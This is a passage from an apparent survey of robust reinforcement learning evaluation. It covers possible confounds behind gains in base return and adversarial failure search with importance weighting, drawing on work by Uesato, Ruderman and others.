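Longer training is the most mundane explanation for the gains and the easiest to check. Chen and colleagues' training curves show PPO still improving between one and two million steps, so a competing method trained for five million has an obvious advantage. But extra steps can't explain every gain, because all methods in RRLS had five million steps and M2TD3 still beat ordinary training on the grid. Short training can also put robust methods at a disadvantage. On the walker, ordinary training and domain randomization improved quickly at first, while RARL stabilized only near the end. If Zouitine and colleagues had stopped after two million steps, RARL would probably have looked worse.

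Disturbances may also act as regularization, keeping the policy from relying on irrelevant details of its training, or push it into situations it would not otherwise explore. Noise in the reward does not push the robot or falsify its sensors, so if the policy really did better after training with Robust-Gymnasium's noisy rewards, the gain did not come from practice at recovering from a disturbance. Tessler and colleagues' takeovers, by contrast, seemed to need the disturbance itself to produce their full gain. Both effects probably occur.

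One could separate these explanations by comparing four policies in the undisturbed environment: an ordinary policy with well-tuned settings, a second trained for longer, a third trained with random disturbances, and a fourth trained against an adversary. If the second matched the fourth, the gain would come from training time. If the third matched the fourth, the adversary would be unnecessary. None of the three benchmarks includes such a comparison. Until one does, it seems safer to treat a rise in base return as a sign that the ordinary policy needs more work than to assume that robustness does not reduce base performance.

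### Why random testing misses rare failures

All of these benchmarks run a limited number of episodes in each condition. RobustRLlib's main experiment uses 100 per method, 20 for each of five seeds. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes usually won't appear in so few, like the gust in 100 training flights.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A tester who picks starting poses at random would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A test of 1,000 episodes would find no fall 99% of the time. If a more cautious policy never fell but earned slightly less reward, the shorter test would usually show the lower reward but not the reduction in falls.

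Their solution uses the failures of earlier, clumsier versions of the same agent:

1. During training, record each episode's starting pose, how far training had progressed, and whether the humanoid fell.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of a fall.
3. To test the final agent, draw many starting poses at random, but run only the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat until the agent falls.

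Across five trained agents, this search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving task, it found a crash in a median of five episodes instead of 1,000. Replaying the poses that had caused falls in training took many more episodes than the search, with a median of about 10,000 for the humanoid. The predictor does better because it can identify dangerous poses that the agent never encountered in training.

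Finding one failure doesn't tell the tester how common failures are. For that, Uesato and colleagues run dangerous starts more often and correct for it with importance weights. Let $p(x)$ be the normal probability of a starting condition $x$, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $f(x)$ the chance of failure from there. The variance of the estimate depends on

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}.$$

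The variance of the estimate is smallest when $q(x)$, the probability of selecting start $x$, is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the start's normal frequency and $f(x)$ is its probability of failure. If one starting pose is 100 times as likely as another to lead to a fall, its selection rate relative to its normal frequency should be only 10 times as high. An inaccurate predictor of $f(x)$ makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as every start that can fail has some chance of being selected.

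The search works only if the final agent fails in roughly the same ways as its predecessors. If training removed all the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor would pick the wrong poses to test. The search also covers only starting conditions, so finding failures caused by a gust in mid-flight would require searching over the timing and direction of the wind as well.

Agents with excellent average scores can still fail at surprisingly simple tasks. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in randomly generated mazes. The researchers adjusted the walls to make the agents do worse, and found simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Other agents failed in the same mazes, including some with very different network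 designs. Testing a new agent therefore takes less work, since one can start with the mazes in which earlier agents failed. But running several agents and comparing their answers gives less protection than one might hope, because they may all fail under the same conditions.

Newer robustness tests also search, but usually over a handful of parameters. A grid of ten values for each of three parameters has 1,000 points, while the same grid for ten parameters has 10 billion. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses an evolutionary search, which tries a group of parameter settings and then concentrates on the regions where the policy does worst. The paper checks this search against a grid on problems small enough for a grid. That check is impractical with more parameters, and a search that misses the worst setting makes a policy look safer than it is. Andam and colleagues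 reduce that risk for falsified observations by using 2,328 attackers per method, but there could still be a worse attack that none of them found.
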